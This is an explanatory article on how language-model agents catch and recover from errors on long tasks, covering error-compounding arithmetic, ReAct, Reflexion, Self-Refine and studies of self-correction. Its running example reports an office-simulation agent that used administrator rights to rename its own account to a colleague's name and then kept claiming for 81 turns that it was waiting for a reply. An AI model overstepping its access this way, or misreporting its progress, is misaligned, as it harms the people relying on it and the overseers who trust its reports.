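# Replanning, reflection and error recovery in language-model agents on long tasks

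## Language-model agents, long tasks and the arithmetic of errors

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, a neural network trained to produce text, to pursue a goal by repeatedly choosing actions and reading their results. The actions may be terminal commands, clicks on a web page, database queries or messages to a person. Many tasks given to agents take dozens or hundreds of steps, and an early mistake can spoil everything that builds on it. Engineers therefore want agents that catch their own mistakes and change course. How reliable this makes agents on work that takes people hours or days depends on how good the feedback is, whether errors can be undone, and how high a success rate the user demands.

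### An agent at work

A language model cannot act by itself. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, describes a model as something that takes in text, puts out text and stops, with no memory between calls. The program around the model, called the scaffold or harness, sends it instructions, describes the available tools, carries out the tool calls, feeds back the results and decides when to stop. Some engineers use "scaffold" only for the instructions and "harness" for the part that runs this loop, but usage has not settled. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, points out that any test of an agent tests the model and the harness together.

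*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) takes its running example from a simulated software company. The agent's task was to ask a colleague named Alex Turner, over the company chat, where to find a code repository, then to copy the repository and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the chat and used them to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

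The 201-event log of that run is its trajectory, the ordered record of an agent's reasoning, actions and observations in one attempt. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) write a trajectory as a first observation followed by a triple of reasoning, action and resulting observation for each step. The agent draws its next action from a probability distribution π(· | g, τ), where g is the goal and τ is the trajectory so far. The trajectory therefore also serves as the agent's working memory, and a false statement in it can influence every later decision.

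The number of steps is a poor measure of how long such a task is. Only two of the 98 actions in the office run, the new account name and the message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent. Wang and colleagues call a task long-horizon when its outcome depends on keeping track of state and dependencies, or on recovering, across repeated interactions, which means that many steps depend on earlier ones.

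### Open and closed loops

Control engineers distinguish between open-loop and closed-loop control. An open-loop controller acts without measuring the result. For example, a timer that runs the boiler for an hour every morning heats the house whether it is cold or warm. A closed-loop controller, such as a thermostat, measures the result and uses it to adjust the next action. A language-model agent would be working in an open loop if it wrote out all its commands at the start and ran them without checking the results. An agent works in a closed loop if it reads each result before choosing the next action. It can then replan, which means changing the remaining steps during execution because of what it has observed.

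A closed loop does not guarantee that an agent will correct its errors. The office agent kept receiving observations, but it went on waiting even though two of them contained evidence of its error.

Roboticists argued over plans and feedback decades ago. Shakey, a mobile robot from the research institute SRI in the late 1960s, and several later robots sensed a room, built a model of it, computed a plan inside the model and then carried out the plan. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought this was the wrong way to organise intelligence. In *Planning Is Just a Way of Avoiding Figuring Out What to Do Next* (1987), he called the division into planning and execution a mere intuition that only evidence from working systems could confirm. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), he added that the planner in such robots "could ignore the actual world", that the robots were painfully slow even in specially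 prepared rooms, and that nobody had extended them to surroundings that kept changing. His own robots used sensor readings to drive behaviour directly, without a complete world model. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes the typical accident under open-loop execution. One step has an unexpected outcome, the robot performs the following steps in the wrong circumstances, and a researcher has to chase it to press the emergency stop.

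Execution monitoring is an older answer to the same difficulty, and it keeps the plan. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, gave SRI's robot Shakey a supervising program, PLANEX, which stored the plan together with the conditions that each remaining stretch of it required. After every action, PLANEX searched backwards from the goal for the latest stretch whose conditions held, and ran the first action of that stretch. It could therefore skip steps that an accident had made unnecessary and repeat steps that had failed. It called for a new plan only when no stretch fitted the situation. Fikes and colleagues noted that generating a whole new plan after each step would remove many execution problems, but rejected this as "too costly". Because Shakey checked the world while it acted, Brooks's objection applies less to it than to pure open-loop execution.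 His reservation was that Shakey's world hardly changed. In some experiments a "gremlin" secretly moved a block, perhaps once in many hours. The later planner described in Wilkins (1984), *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, could also replan, but it assumed that information about the world arrived as ready-made logical statements.

Neither camp won outright. Herbert, an ambitious soda-can-fetching robot built on Brooks's design, never completed its task flawlessly as far as Gat could find, and many robot builders settled on a compromise with a fast reactive layer, a slow planner and a sequencer between them. Language-model agents have reopened the question because they ordinarily choose the next step after every observation, a pattern that ReAct, a method from 2022, made standard. Something close to this was impractical for the 1972 system. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply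 to Brooks, proposed operating systems and databases as a test bed for agents, and language-model agents mostly work in such surroundings. An agent working in software avoids much of the trouble with cameras and sonar, but the office run suggests that it can still have trouble interpreting what it reads.

### The arithmetic of errors

Suppose that a task takes n steps, that an agent gets each step wrong with probability e, and that a single error ruins the result. The agent succeeds only if it gets every step right, and the chance of that is

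(1 − e)^n.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that the probability of success over n steps, with error rate e at each step, is (1 − e)^n if errors at different steps are independent and the final answer is correct if and only if every step is. The same proof gives an upper bound of exp(−en), so success falls at least exponentially with the number of steps. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step has a less than 50% chance of success over 69 steps.

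Now let the agent repair a share r of its errors before they do harm. Lasting errors then occur at the lower rate e(1 − r), and the chance of success becomes (1 − e(1 − r))^n. For an error rate of 1% and a task of 500 steps, this gives:

| Share of errors repaired (r) | Effective error rate per step | Unrepaired errors expected in 500 steps | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5 | 0.7% |
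| 0.5 | 0.5% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.99 | 0.01% | 0.05 | 95% |

The gains are very uneven. Repairing half of all errors raises success by only about seven percentage points, while going from half to nine tenths adds more than fifty. Duan and colleagues found that agents resolved 725 of 1,403 errors without help on web and desktop tasks, which as a value of r would be close to the table's second row.

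The share of its errors that an agent has to repair depends on the success rate the user needs. In the 500-step example, the agent has to repair about 86% of its errors to succeed half the time, about 96% to succeed four times in five, and 99.8% to succeed 99 times in 100. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a given probability, and researchers usually report it for a probability of 50% or 80%. Someone who lets an agent make payments will probably want a higher success rate than either.

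The formula also gives the same result whether an agent avoids an error or repairs it, so cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% has the same effect as repairing 90% of errors at the 1% rate.

Real agents break the assumptions behind this arithmetic, most obviously the assumption that errors are independent. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* that in software engineering, 40.4% of the steps right after a wrong step were also wrong, against 3.0% of the steps right after a correct one. In computer use, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%. Some of that gap may reflect task difficulty, since a hard task will produce many wrong steps whether or not one causes the next.

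Dependence between errors can make the simple formula too pessimistic. If an agent makes no errors on half of all tasks and errs at 2% of steps on the other half, its average error rate is 1%, but about half of its 500-step runs succeed, not the 0.7% that the formula predicts. The harm from dependence is mainly to r, because an agent that has just made an error has to repair it during the steps when it is most likely to make another.

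The consequences of an error also differ from step to step. A wrong search query wastes a moment, whereas a wrong payment may be permanent. Wang and colleagues note that an engineer can reset a test database but "a sent message stays sent". For errors that can't be undone, later checking cannot raise r to 1.

The formula also omits the extra steps that repair takes, each with its own chance of error. Repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. If the 500-step task grew in the same proportion, to 2,000 steps, the chance of success at r = 0.9 would fall from 61% to 14%.

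How soon an agent recovers from an error also matters. Wang and colleagues model this by letting a run be clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. With no recovery, about 10% of runs have avoided irreversible failure after 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, about 60% have avoided it. These parameters are illustrative, not measured, but the model clarifies that r is the share of errors from which a run recovers before it fails for good. With a 25% chance of recovery and a 5% chance of failure per step, that share is five in six. Putting r = 5/6 and e = 3% into the simple formula gives almost the same result, 61% over 100 steps. An agent can therefore improve its odds by recovering sooner, and its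 user can improve them by choosing an environment in which errors take longer to become permanent.

### Four tasks after an error

The number r covers several abilities. After an error, an agent has to notice that something is wrong, find the cause, change the plan and repair the damage. In a short run from the data of Duan and colleagues, an agent was looking up a flight on Delta's website. At step 3 it selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem at step 5, and at step 8 it reopened Delta's site and resumed the query.

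An agent notices a fault most easily when it is an explicit failure, meaning one that the environment reports, for instance with an error message. The renamed account in the office run was a silent error, a wrong action that the environment presented as normal. A verifier, which is a check outside the model's judgement such as a test suite, can reveal some silent errors. In an example from Anthropic, a booking agent ends its run by announcing that it has booked a flight, but only the database shows whether a reservation exists.

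An agent can notice a problem without identifying its cause. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs. In 29 of them, an agent, a tool or a verifier had flagged a deviation, but no response fully removed it. Typically the agent replanned its next action but kept the false belief that had led it into a loop, and the loop came back in another form. Because the sample contained only failed runs, it cannot show how often replanning works. One way to look for the cause of a problem is self-reflection, in which a model writes a critique of its own attempt and uses it to guide a revision or a new attempt.

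A better plan does not by itself repair earlier damage. If the office agent had realised its mistake and written to the real Alex Turner, it might have got the server running while its own account was still under someone else's name. Correction means undoing or fixing the specific effect of an error. Complete recovery also requires the agent to finish the task without causing new damage or breaking rules along the way.

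If an agent needs all four abilities for every repair and each works 90% of the time, it repairs only 0.9^4, or 66%, of its errors and completes the 500-step task 18% of the time. To repair 99% of errors, each ability would have to work about 99.7% of the time. Real recoveries do not always fit this model. Of the 725 that Duan and colleagues counted, 172 came without any visible sign that the agent had recognised its error. They give the hypothetical example of an agent that switches back and forth between two product pages, learns nothing new, and then picks the product that meets the requirements.

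## Interleaving reasoning with action

Observers usually judge whether an agent has recognised an error by reading the reasoning it writes between actions. In *ReAct* (2022), Yao, Zhao and colleagues proposed that a language model should alternate between reasoning and acting.

### The ReAct loop

An ordinary agent chooses each action from some set A, such as the legal moves of a game. Yao and colleagues enlarged this set to A ∪ L, where L contains all possible text, and called an action from L a thought. A thought adds text to the context, the record that the model reads before each decision, but doesn't change the environment or produce an observation. After a thought, the model writes an ordinary action, the scaffold carries it out and adds the observation to the context, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that it has finished.

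Yao and colleagues used PaLM-540B, a language model from Google, without any further training. They showed it the format by placing a few worked examples, with thoughts that people had written, in front of each new task. One example asks for the elevation of the area into which the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, extends. The available actions are to search Wikipedia, to look up a phrase on the current page, and to finish with an answer. In paraphrase, the example runs as follows:

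| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Find the orogeny, then the area, then its elevation | Search "Colorado orogeny" | A summary that does not mention an eastern sector |
| Look for the eastern sector | Look up "eastern sector" | It extends into the High Plains |
| Find the elevation of the High Plains | Search "High Plains" | The name can mean either of two regions |
| Search for the American region instead | Search "High Plains (United States)" | The land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
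| This answers the question | Finish with "1,800 to 7,000 ft" | |

The search for "High Plains" returned an ambiguous result instead of the expected elevation, so the agent changed the search in its next thought. An open-loop script would have kept looking for an elevation on a page that had none.

For comparison, Yao and colleagues prepared a version of each example without the thoughts, which they called Act. The Act version of this example contains the same actions, including the switch to the American region. An agent can therefore respond to an observation without writing anything about it. ReAct combines feedback after every action with written reasoning about that feedback, and evidence that one of these is valuable does not show that the other is.

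### Feedback without much reasoning

The clearest early test of feedback came from robotics. In *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022), a language model chose among skills that a kitchen robot had already learned, such as picking up an object or opening a drawer. The baseline, an earlier system called SayCan in which the model was not told whether a skill had worked, completed 30.8% of the tasks. Telling the model whether each skill had succeeded raised the rate to 48.7%, and adding a list of the objects present raised it to 60.4%. When people deliberately made the robot's skills fail, SayCan completed none of the tasks that combined moving around with handling objects, while the version with both kinds of feedback completed 75%.

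In a separate experiment, a robot arm succeeded in 20% of runs when the system observed the table only once, at the start, and in 90% when it received object and success reports after every action. Each task had only ten runs. In the kitchen, people supplied the object lists, so the feedback was better than the robot could have obtained itself. When the automatic success detector wrongly reported a failure, the robot repeated work it had already done. When it wrongly reported a success, the model had no indication that the action had failed. Huang and colleagues also saw the model ignore correct feedback and propose actions on objects that were not there.

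### The original results

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on two kinds of task. ALFWorld is a text game in which the agent carries out household chores in a simulated home, and a game can take more than 50 steps. WebShop is a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, where the agent has to buy one that fits a description. HotpotQA consists of questions whose answers require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and FEVER of claims to check against Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of tasks that PaLM-540B got right:

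| Test | Reasoning only | Acting only | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, best of six prompts | | 45 | 71 |
| WebShop | | 30.1 | 40.0 |
| HotpotQA | 29.4 | 25.7 | 27.4 |
| FEVER | 56.3 | 58.9 | 60.9 |

On ALFWorld, even the worst of the six ReAct prompts (48%) beat the best prompt without thoughts. Yao and colleagues also tried limiting thoughts to restating the goal and the current subgoal, in imitation of Inner Monologue. The best of these prompts reached 53%, and the agents often misjudged when a subgoal was complete. On the question sets, thoughts added only about two percentage points, and on HotpotQA the model did better when it reasoned from memory without searching. The best results on HotpotQA came from running ReAct first and falling back on memory if it found no answer within seven steps.

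The agents were far from dependable. Human experts succeeded on 59.6% of the WebShop tasks. The agents' mistakes also had little consequence in these environments, since they could not edit Wikipedia or make real purchases.

Yao and colleagues examined 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA runs from ReAct, and as many from reasoning alone. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. Searching kept the model closer to the facts but did not make it good at changing course. Reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for reasoning alone, and frequently involved a loop in which the model repeated its earlier thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues suspected that the loops came from greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next word. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed searches that returned nothing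 useful, after which the model struggled to reformulate its approach.

### The brittle-foundations study

Two years later, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, asked whether the thoughts had caused the improvement. They kept the ALFWorld games and changed only the two worked examples in the prompt. In one variant, they gathered all the thoughts at the start of each example. In another, they replaced the thoughts with a placebo, an all-purpose encouragement to work step by step. They also swapped the names of objects and places for synonyms, so that a cabinet became a cupboard, and in the harshest variant they took both examples from a different type of chore. These are the percentages of games that each model completed:

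| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct examples | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50 |
| Both examples from another type of chore | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

Moving the thoughts helped three of the four models, and the placebo did little harm to the GPT models. Examples of a different type of chore sharply reduced all four models' success, even though the chores share most of their actions. When GPT-3.5 Instruct saw examples of putting one object somewhere and then had to put two objects there, its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. Verma and colleagues concluded that the models were mostly imitating the examples, and that ReAct worked because its designers had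 supplied examples of the same type of chore as the task.

The final version of the study, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added a comparison between ReAct and acting alone. A version of GPT-4 completed 70% of 60 ALFWorld games without thoughts and 26.7% with ReAct. Claude 3 Opus did better with ReAct, completing 56.6% of the games compared with 43.3% without thoughts. On WebShop, every model scored between 1% and 8% with every prompt, which is too low to tell the methods apart.

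The study shows that the advantage Yao and colleagues found with PaLM does not carry over to every model. The stronger claim, that the content of thoughts hardly matters, does not fit Claude 3 Opus well, because its success rate fell by almost half with placebo thoughts. Part of the variation may also have come from formatting. GPT-4o scored zero on ALFWorld under every prompt because it wrapped its actions in justifications that the game could not interpret, and a model that struggles with the format will depend on similar examples. Dissimilar examples also hurt the variant with all thoughts at the start, which dropped from 46.6% to 10.4% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the dependence on examples is not limited to interleaving.

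More importantly for long tasks, the agents in every variant still received an observation after each action. The experiments therefore cast doubt on written thoughts but did not test the value of feedback. Bhambri and colleagues note that the thoughts can be gathered at the start only because nothing in ALFWorld changes unless the agent changes it.

### Models trained to reason between tool calls

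Developers now train models on the loop itself, so current agents depend much less on worked examples. Yao and colleagues had already found that such training helped on a small scale. With prompting alone, ReAct was the worst of four methods on HotpotQA for the smaller PaLM models. After training on 3,000 successful runs, it was the best, and the trained 8-billion-parameter model beat the 62-billion-parameter model prompted with any of the four methods. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), from the AI company MiniMax, describes the same approach at full scale, using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on large numbers of agent trajectories whose results a program or another model can check. The criticism of ReAct's examples does not apply directly to such models, but a related concern is that they may do worse on tasks unlike those in their training.

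Models that reason well do not necessarily interleave reasoning with tool use. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports that Qwen3 "thinking" models, which Alibaba trained to reason at length before answering, made almost no calls to an available Python tool in 400 attempts at competition mathematics. They began to combine reasoning with tool calls only after further training. Whether a model keeps its earlier reasoning also matters. In *DeepTool* (2026), a model that kept it in context from one tool call to the next did better on all seven benchmarks than a version that kept only the tool outputs and had to reconstruct its conclusions from them.

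It is less clear whether a model should write reasoning before each action. In the most direct comparison, *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained the same models to answer questions with a search engine under two sets of instructions. One required written reasoning whenever new information arrived, and the other let the model search or answer immediately. Averaged over seven question sets, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 42.2% of questions correctly without the required reasoning and 40.3% with it. The gap was in the same direction but smaller for a 3-billion-parameter model. Training with the reasoning instructions also became unstable, as the model learned to add passages of reasoning that did not improve its answers. The difference in accuracy is small, and the larger model did better with required reasoning on two of the seven sets. These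 agents also needed only about two searches per question, so they had little to keep track of.

Added reasoning did not reliably help in other tests either. In *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026), forcing customer-service agents to write a private thought before every step did not consistently improve their results. *ToolSearcher* (2026) measured how well models pick the right tools from a large collection, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong choices and omissions. Switching on the built-in thinking mode lowered the score of all three Qwen models in the comparison, in the worst case from 0.461 to 0.268. The paper suggests that reasoning without training for the task can lead the search away from the tools it needs.

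*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that agents that reasoned longer and called tools less often succeeded in over 70% of their tool calls, a much higher rate than agents that reasoned briefly and called tools frequently. But the first group also included the strongest models, so longer reasoning may be as much a sign of a capable model as a cause of its success.

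Reasoning between calls probably helps most when the model has something to work out, such as the next step of a calculation, and when training has rewarded it for reasoning well. None of these experiments varied both conditions. Xu and colleagues and *ToolSearcher* also used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so their results are a poor guide to what the strongest current models gain from reasoning over hundreds of steps.

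### What the loop guarantees

The loop lets a model take the latest observation into account in each decision, whether or not it writes out its thoughts, but the model can still misread what it sees. In one failed ALFWorld run that Bhambri and colleagues reproduce, the agent had to put a pencil on a shelf. It received accurate observations and wrote a fluent thought about each. After finding the pencil, it went to the first shelf, saw that the shelf was empty, and concluded that it needed a different one. The second shelf held a mug, so the agent went looking for an empty shelf. After several more attempts, it decided that no place in the room would accept the pencil.

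The loop also does not make an agent abandon a failing approach. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, repeated incorrect actions in ALFWorld until it ran out of permitted steps. The general problem persists in more recent models, since the unrepaired errors that Duan and colleagues counted came from agents running on models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, add that choosing one step at a time is short-sighted even when the agent has complete information. The loop gives an agent regular opportunities to notice an error, but the model still has to recognise that its approach has failed. Methods such as Reflexion try to help it do so through self-reflection.

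## Self-reflection: can a model find its own mistakes?

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), agents write down a lesson after each failed attempt at a task and read it before the next attempt. This changes only the text that the model reads, whereas conventional reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

### The Reflexion algorithm

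The method has five steps:

1. An actor, such as a ReAct agent, attempts the task and leaves a trajectory.
2. An evaluator scores the trajectory, often simply as a success or a failure. The evaluator can be a program, a hand-written rule or a language model.
3. After a failure, a language model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier lessons, and writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do instead.
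4. The scaffold stores this lesson in a memory that usually holds only the last one to three, because the prompt has limited room.
5. The scaffold resets the environment, and the actor tries again with the lessons in its prompt. The cycle continues until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out.

In one game from ALFWorld, the simulated household, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On its first attempt it found a mug on desk 1, where the lamp also stood, but then walked to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that was not there. Afterward it wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt it went straight to desk 1, picked up the mug and turned on the lamp. It again took the mug first, so the order it had blamed made no difference, and the useful part of the lesson was the lamp's location.

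A GPT-3 agent with Reflexion solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld games over 12 rounds of attempts. A control agent that got the same fresh starts but wrote no lessons stopped improving after six or seven rounds and finished about 22 percentage points behind. In 2023, GPT-4 with Reflexion solved a record 91.0% of HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, compared with 80.1% for GPT-4 alone.

### What Reflexion needs

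These agents learned from external signals that they had failed. ALFWorld reports when a task is complete. In the version that solved 130 games, a hand-written rule also ended any attempt in which the agent took more than 30 actions, or repeated an action and got the same response more than three times. On the HotpotQA question set, the scaffold compared each answer with the correct one and gave the agent the result.

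For programming, the agent wrote up to six of its own tests and ran its code against them. These tests are a weaker signal, because a model that misunderstands the exercise may write tests with the same misunderstanding. On MBPP, another set of Python exercises, 16.3% of the programs that passed the agent's tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Reflexion scored 77.1% on MBPP, lower than GPT-4 alone, which scored 80.1%.

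Shinn and colleagues also removed the tests and the written reflection separately, using 50 hard exercises in the programming language Rust:

| Agent runs its own tests | Agent writes a reflection | Exercises solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% |

Reflection without tests lowered performance, apparently because the agent could not tell when its program was already correct and kept editing it. Running tests without reflection did not help. Each difference in the table is only four exercises, so the results are suggestive at best.

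Reflexion also needs the environment to be reset before every attempt. The lesson about the lamp was useful because the lamp was back on desk 1 when the game restarted, and the effects of the agent's first attempt were gone. The 130 solved games include every game in which any attempt succeeded. An agent making a payment must succeed on the first attempt, because the bank will not restore the account for a second. Programming comes closest to Reflexion's conditions, since an engineer can restore the files and run the tests again.

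Even with resets, the method did not always help. On 100 shopping tasks in WebShop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the agent was not improving and its reflections were unhelpful. They attributed this to the variety of searches WebShop requires.

### Revising an answer without an outside signal

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses no outside signal. A single model writes a draft, criticises it, and revises it using the criticism. The prompt for each revision contains all earlier drafts and comments. The cycle ends when the model finds nothing more to improve, or after four rounds at most. In one example, the model had written a program that added the numbers from 1 to n one at a time. In its feedback, it recommended the formula n(n + 1)/2, and the revised program used it.

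The gains were large on tasks where quality is a matter of degree. Judges, either people or GPT-4, preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue responses in 74.6% of comparisons and its first drafts in 25.4%. In school mathematics, however, GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5 did not improve at all. ChatGPT's feedback on its mathematical solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source identified the wrong answers for the model, the gain rose to more than five points. A critic that always finds something to change will do well on dialogue, because a draft can nearly always be more engaging, but in mathematics it has to detect whether the answer is wrong.

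### The case against self-correction

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that much of the reported success came from how researchers had set up their experiments. Earlier experiments had checked each answer against the true one and stopped the revision as soon as the answer was right, so revision could correct wrong answers but never change right answers to wrong ones. On a multiple-choice test, a model can gain under this rule by guessing again whenever the procedure doesn't stop. Huang, Chen and colleagues used the term "intrinsic self-correction" for revision in which a model has no feedback except its own.

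Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of revision with and without the true answers, for up to two rounds. The tests were GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday matters) and HotpotQA. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping when the true answer is reached | Revised without true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
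| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Without the true answers, every score fell. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and when it changed its answer, it replaced a right answer with a wrong one more often than it corrected a wrong one. The large drop on CommonSenseQA probably occurred because the wrong options in that test are all somewhat plausible, so a request to find problems with an answer pushes the model towards another option. Rewording the request changed the size of the losses but did not produce a gain.

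Huang and colleagues raised two further objections. The first is that revision uses several model calls that could be used in other ways. When three copies of a model debated a problem for two rounds, they produced nine responses and reached 83.0% on GSM8K, while a simple majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%. The second objection concerns the prompt for the first draft. One Self-Refine task was to write a text containing 20 to 30 given words, and revision had raised ChatGPT's score from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues moved the detailed requirements from the feedback prompt to the original instructions, the first drafts scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

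Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed the wider literature up to May 2024. They checked whether each experiment used information that would be missing in practice, such as the true answer, and whether the first answer was the best the model could give. They found no major study in which a model improved its answers to general tasks by prompting itself for feedback under fair conditions. They judged that Reflexion's HotpotQA experiment relied on true answers, but that its game and programming experiments used outside information fairly.

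The survey by Kamoi and colleagues describes exceptions in which self-correction worked. Models corrected themselves without outside help on tasks where answers are easier to check than to produce, such as naming politicians born in New York, where each name can be checked separately. Self-correction also worked when reliable external feedback was available, and after training on large collections of corrections. The survey concluded that models can generally use good feedback but have difficulty producing it.

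### The same error in a different place

A model that leaves an error uncorrected may lack the knowledge to recognise it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. To test these explanations, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same text containing an error either at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued, or in the user's message. When a model's reply to "What is 1 + 1?" began by giving the answer as 3, the model ended its turn without correcting it. When the wrong answer was in the user's message, the model explained that the answer was 2.

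The test material ranged from such trivial questions to school mathematics with planted errors, and to real mistakes from model-written solutions to harder problems. Tsui tested 14 openly available models without special training in long reasoning. These are the average percentages of cases in which they reached the right answer despite the error:

| Where the error stood | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Real mistakes |
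|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |
| In the model's own reply | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| In the model's own reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |

Tsui defined the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

The measure is 0 if the error's location makes no difference and 1 if the model never recovers from an error in its own reply. The average was 64.5%, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. The models therefore had much of the knowledge they needed to correct their errors.

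Training data offer a plausible explanation. The median example in several common instruction datasets contains no word such as "wait" or "however", while the median examples in two collections written by reasoning models contain 30 and 170 such words. A model trained on text in which writers rarely stop and reconsider will rarely do so itself. Tsui also intervened inside two small models, subtracting the average difference between their internal states in the two conditions. For Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics, this raised the share of corrected errors from 1.9% to as much as 31%, while a random change of the same size did almost nothing. The word "Wait" barely shifted the models' internal states in the same direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

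The measured size of the blind spot applies only to errors that someone else inserted. When three small models saw their own mistakes in the user's message, they corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so most of these mistakes may have reflected missing knowledge. Every item in the main tests also contained an error, so the success of "Wait" does not show how often the same prompt would make a model abandon a correct answer, which was the main problem in the experiments of Huang and colleagues.

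### Reasoning models and the cost of a second look

Reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering, showed little or no blind spot in Tsui's test. They often responded to a planted error with an unprompted "Wait". This does not show that they catch most of their natural mistakes. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that most of the reflection such models write after first reaching an answer confirmed that answer, and that the share that turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly below 2%. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

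Models also gain little from revising their own answers on open-ended work. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave 34 models 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law and the humanities, and graded each answer against a checklist of about ten requirements. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 31.3% and GPT-5 29.1% when they revised their answers on their own over up to five turns. Gemini's score rose by 1.8 points, and the scores of the other commercial reasoning models changed by between −0.8 and +2.6 points. The gains may be small partly because the models didn't know what was on the checklist, so they couldn't revise their answers to meet it. On competition mathematics, where the goal is clear, Claude Sonnet 4 did improve its answers by revising them.

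The broadest recent test gave less negative results than the title of Huang and colleagues' paper suggests. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 openly available models revise their answers once without new information. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. Llama 3.1 8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K, but its first score was only 17.4%. Some of that gain may have made up for a poor first attempt, the flaw Huang and colleagues found in Self-Refine.

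Zhang also gives a simple formula for when revision pays. If a is the share of first answers that are right, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H the share of right answers that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)R − aH.

On BoolQ, for example, Llama 3.1 70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell by 1.1 points, because it had started with 2,921 right answers and only 349 wrong ones.

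The formula suggests that routine self-reflection can easily do more harm than good on long tasks. Consider again an agent that gets 99% of its steps right, and suppose that reviewing each step corrects half of the wrong ones. If the review also spoils one right step in 200, the error rate stays at about 1%. If it spoils one in 100, the error rate rises to about 1.5%, and the chance of completing 500 steps without an error falls from 0.7% to less than 0.1%. In the six settings that Zhang breaks down in detail, revision spoiled between 1.4% and 19.1% of right answers. Those were answers to whole questions, so the rates may not carry over to an agent's steps, but they are all well above the 0.5% that would cancel the benefit in this example.

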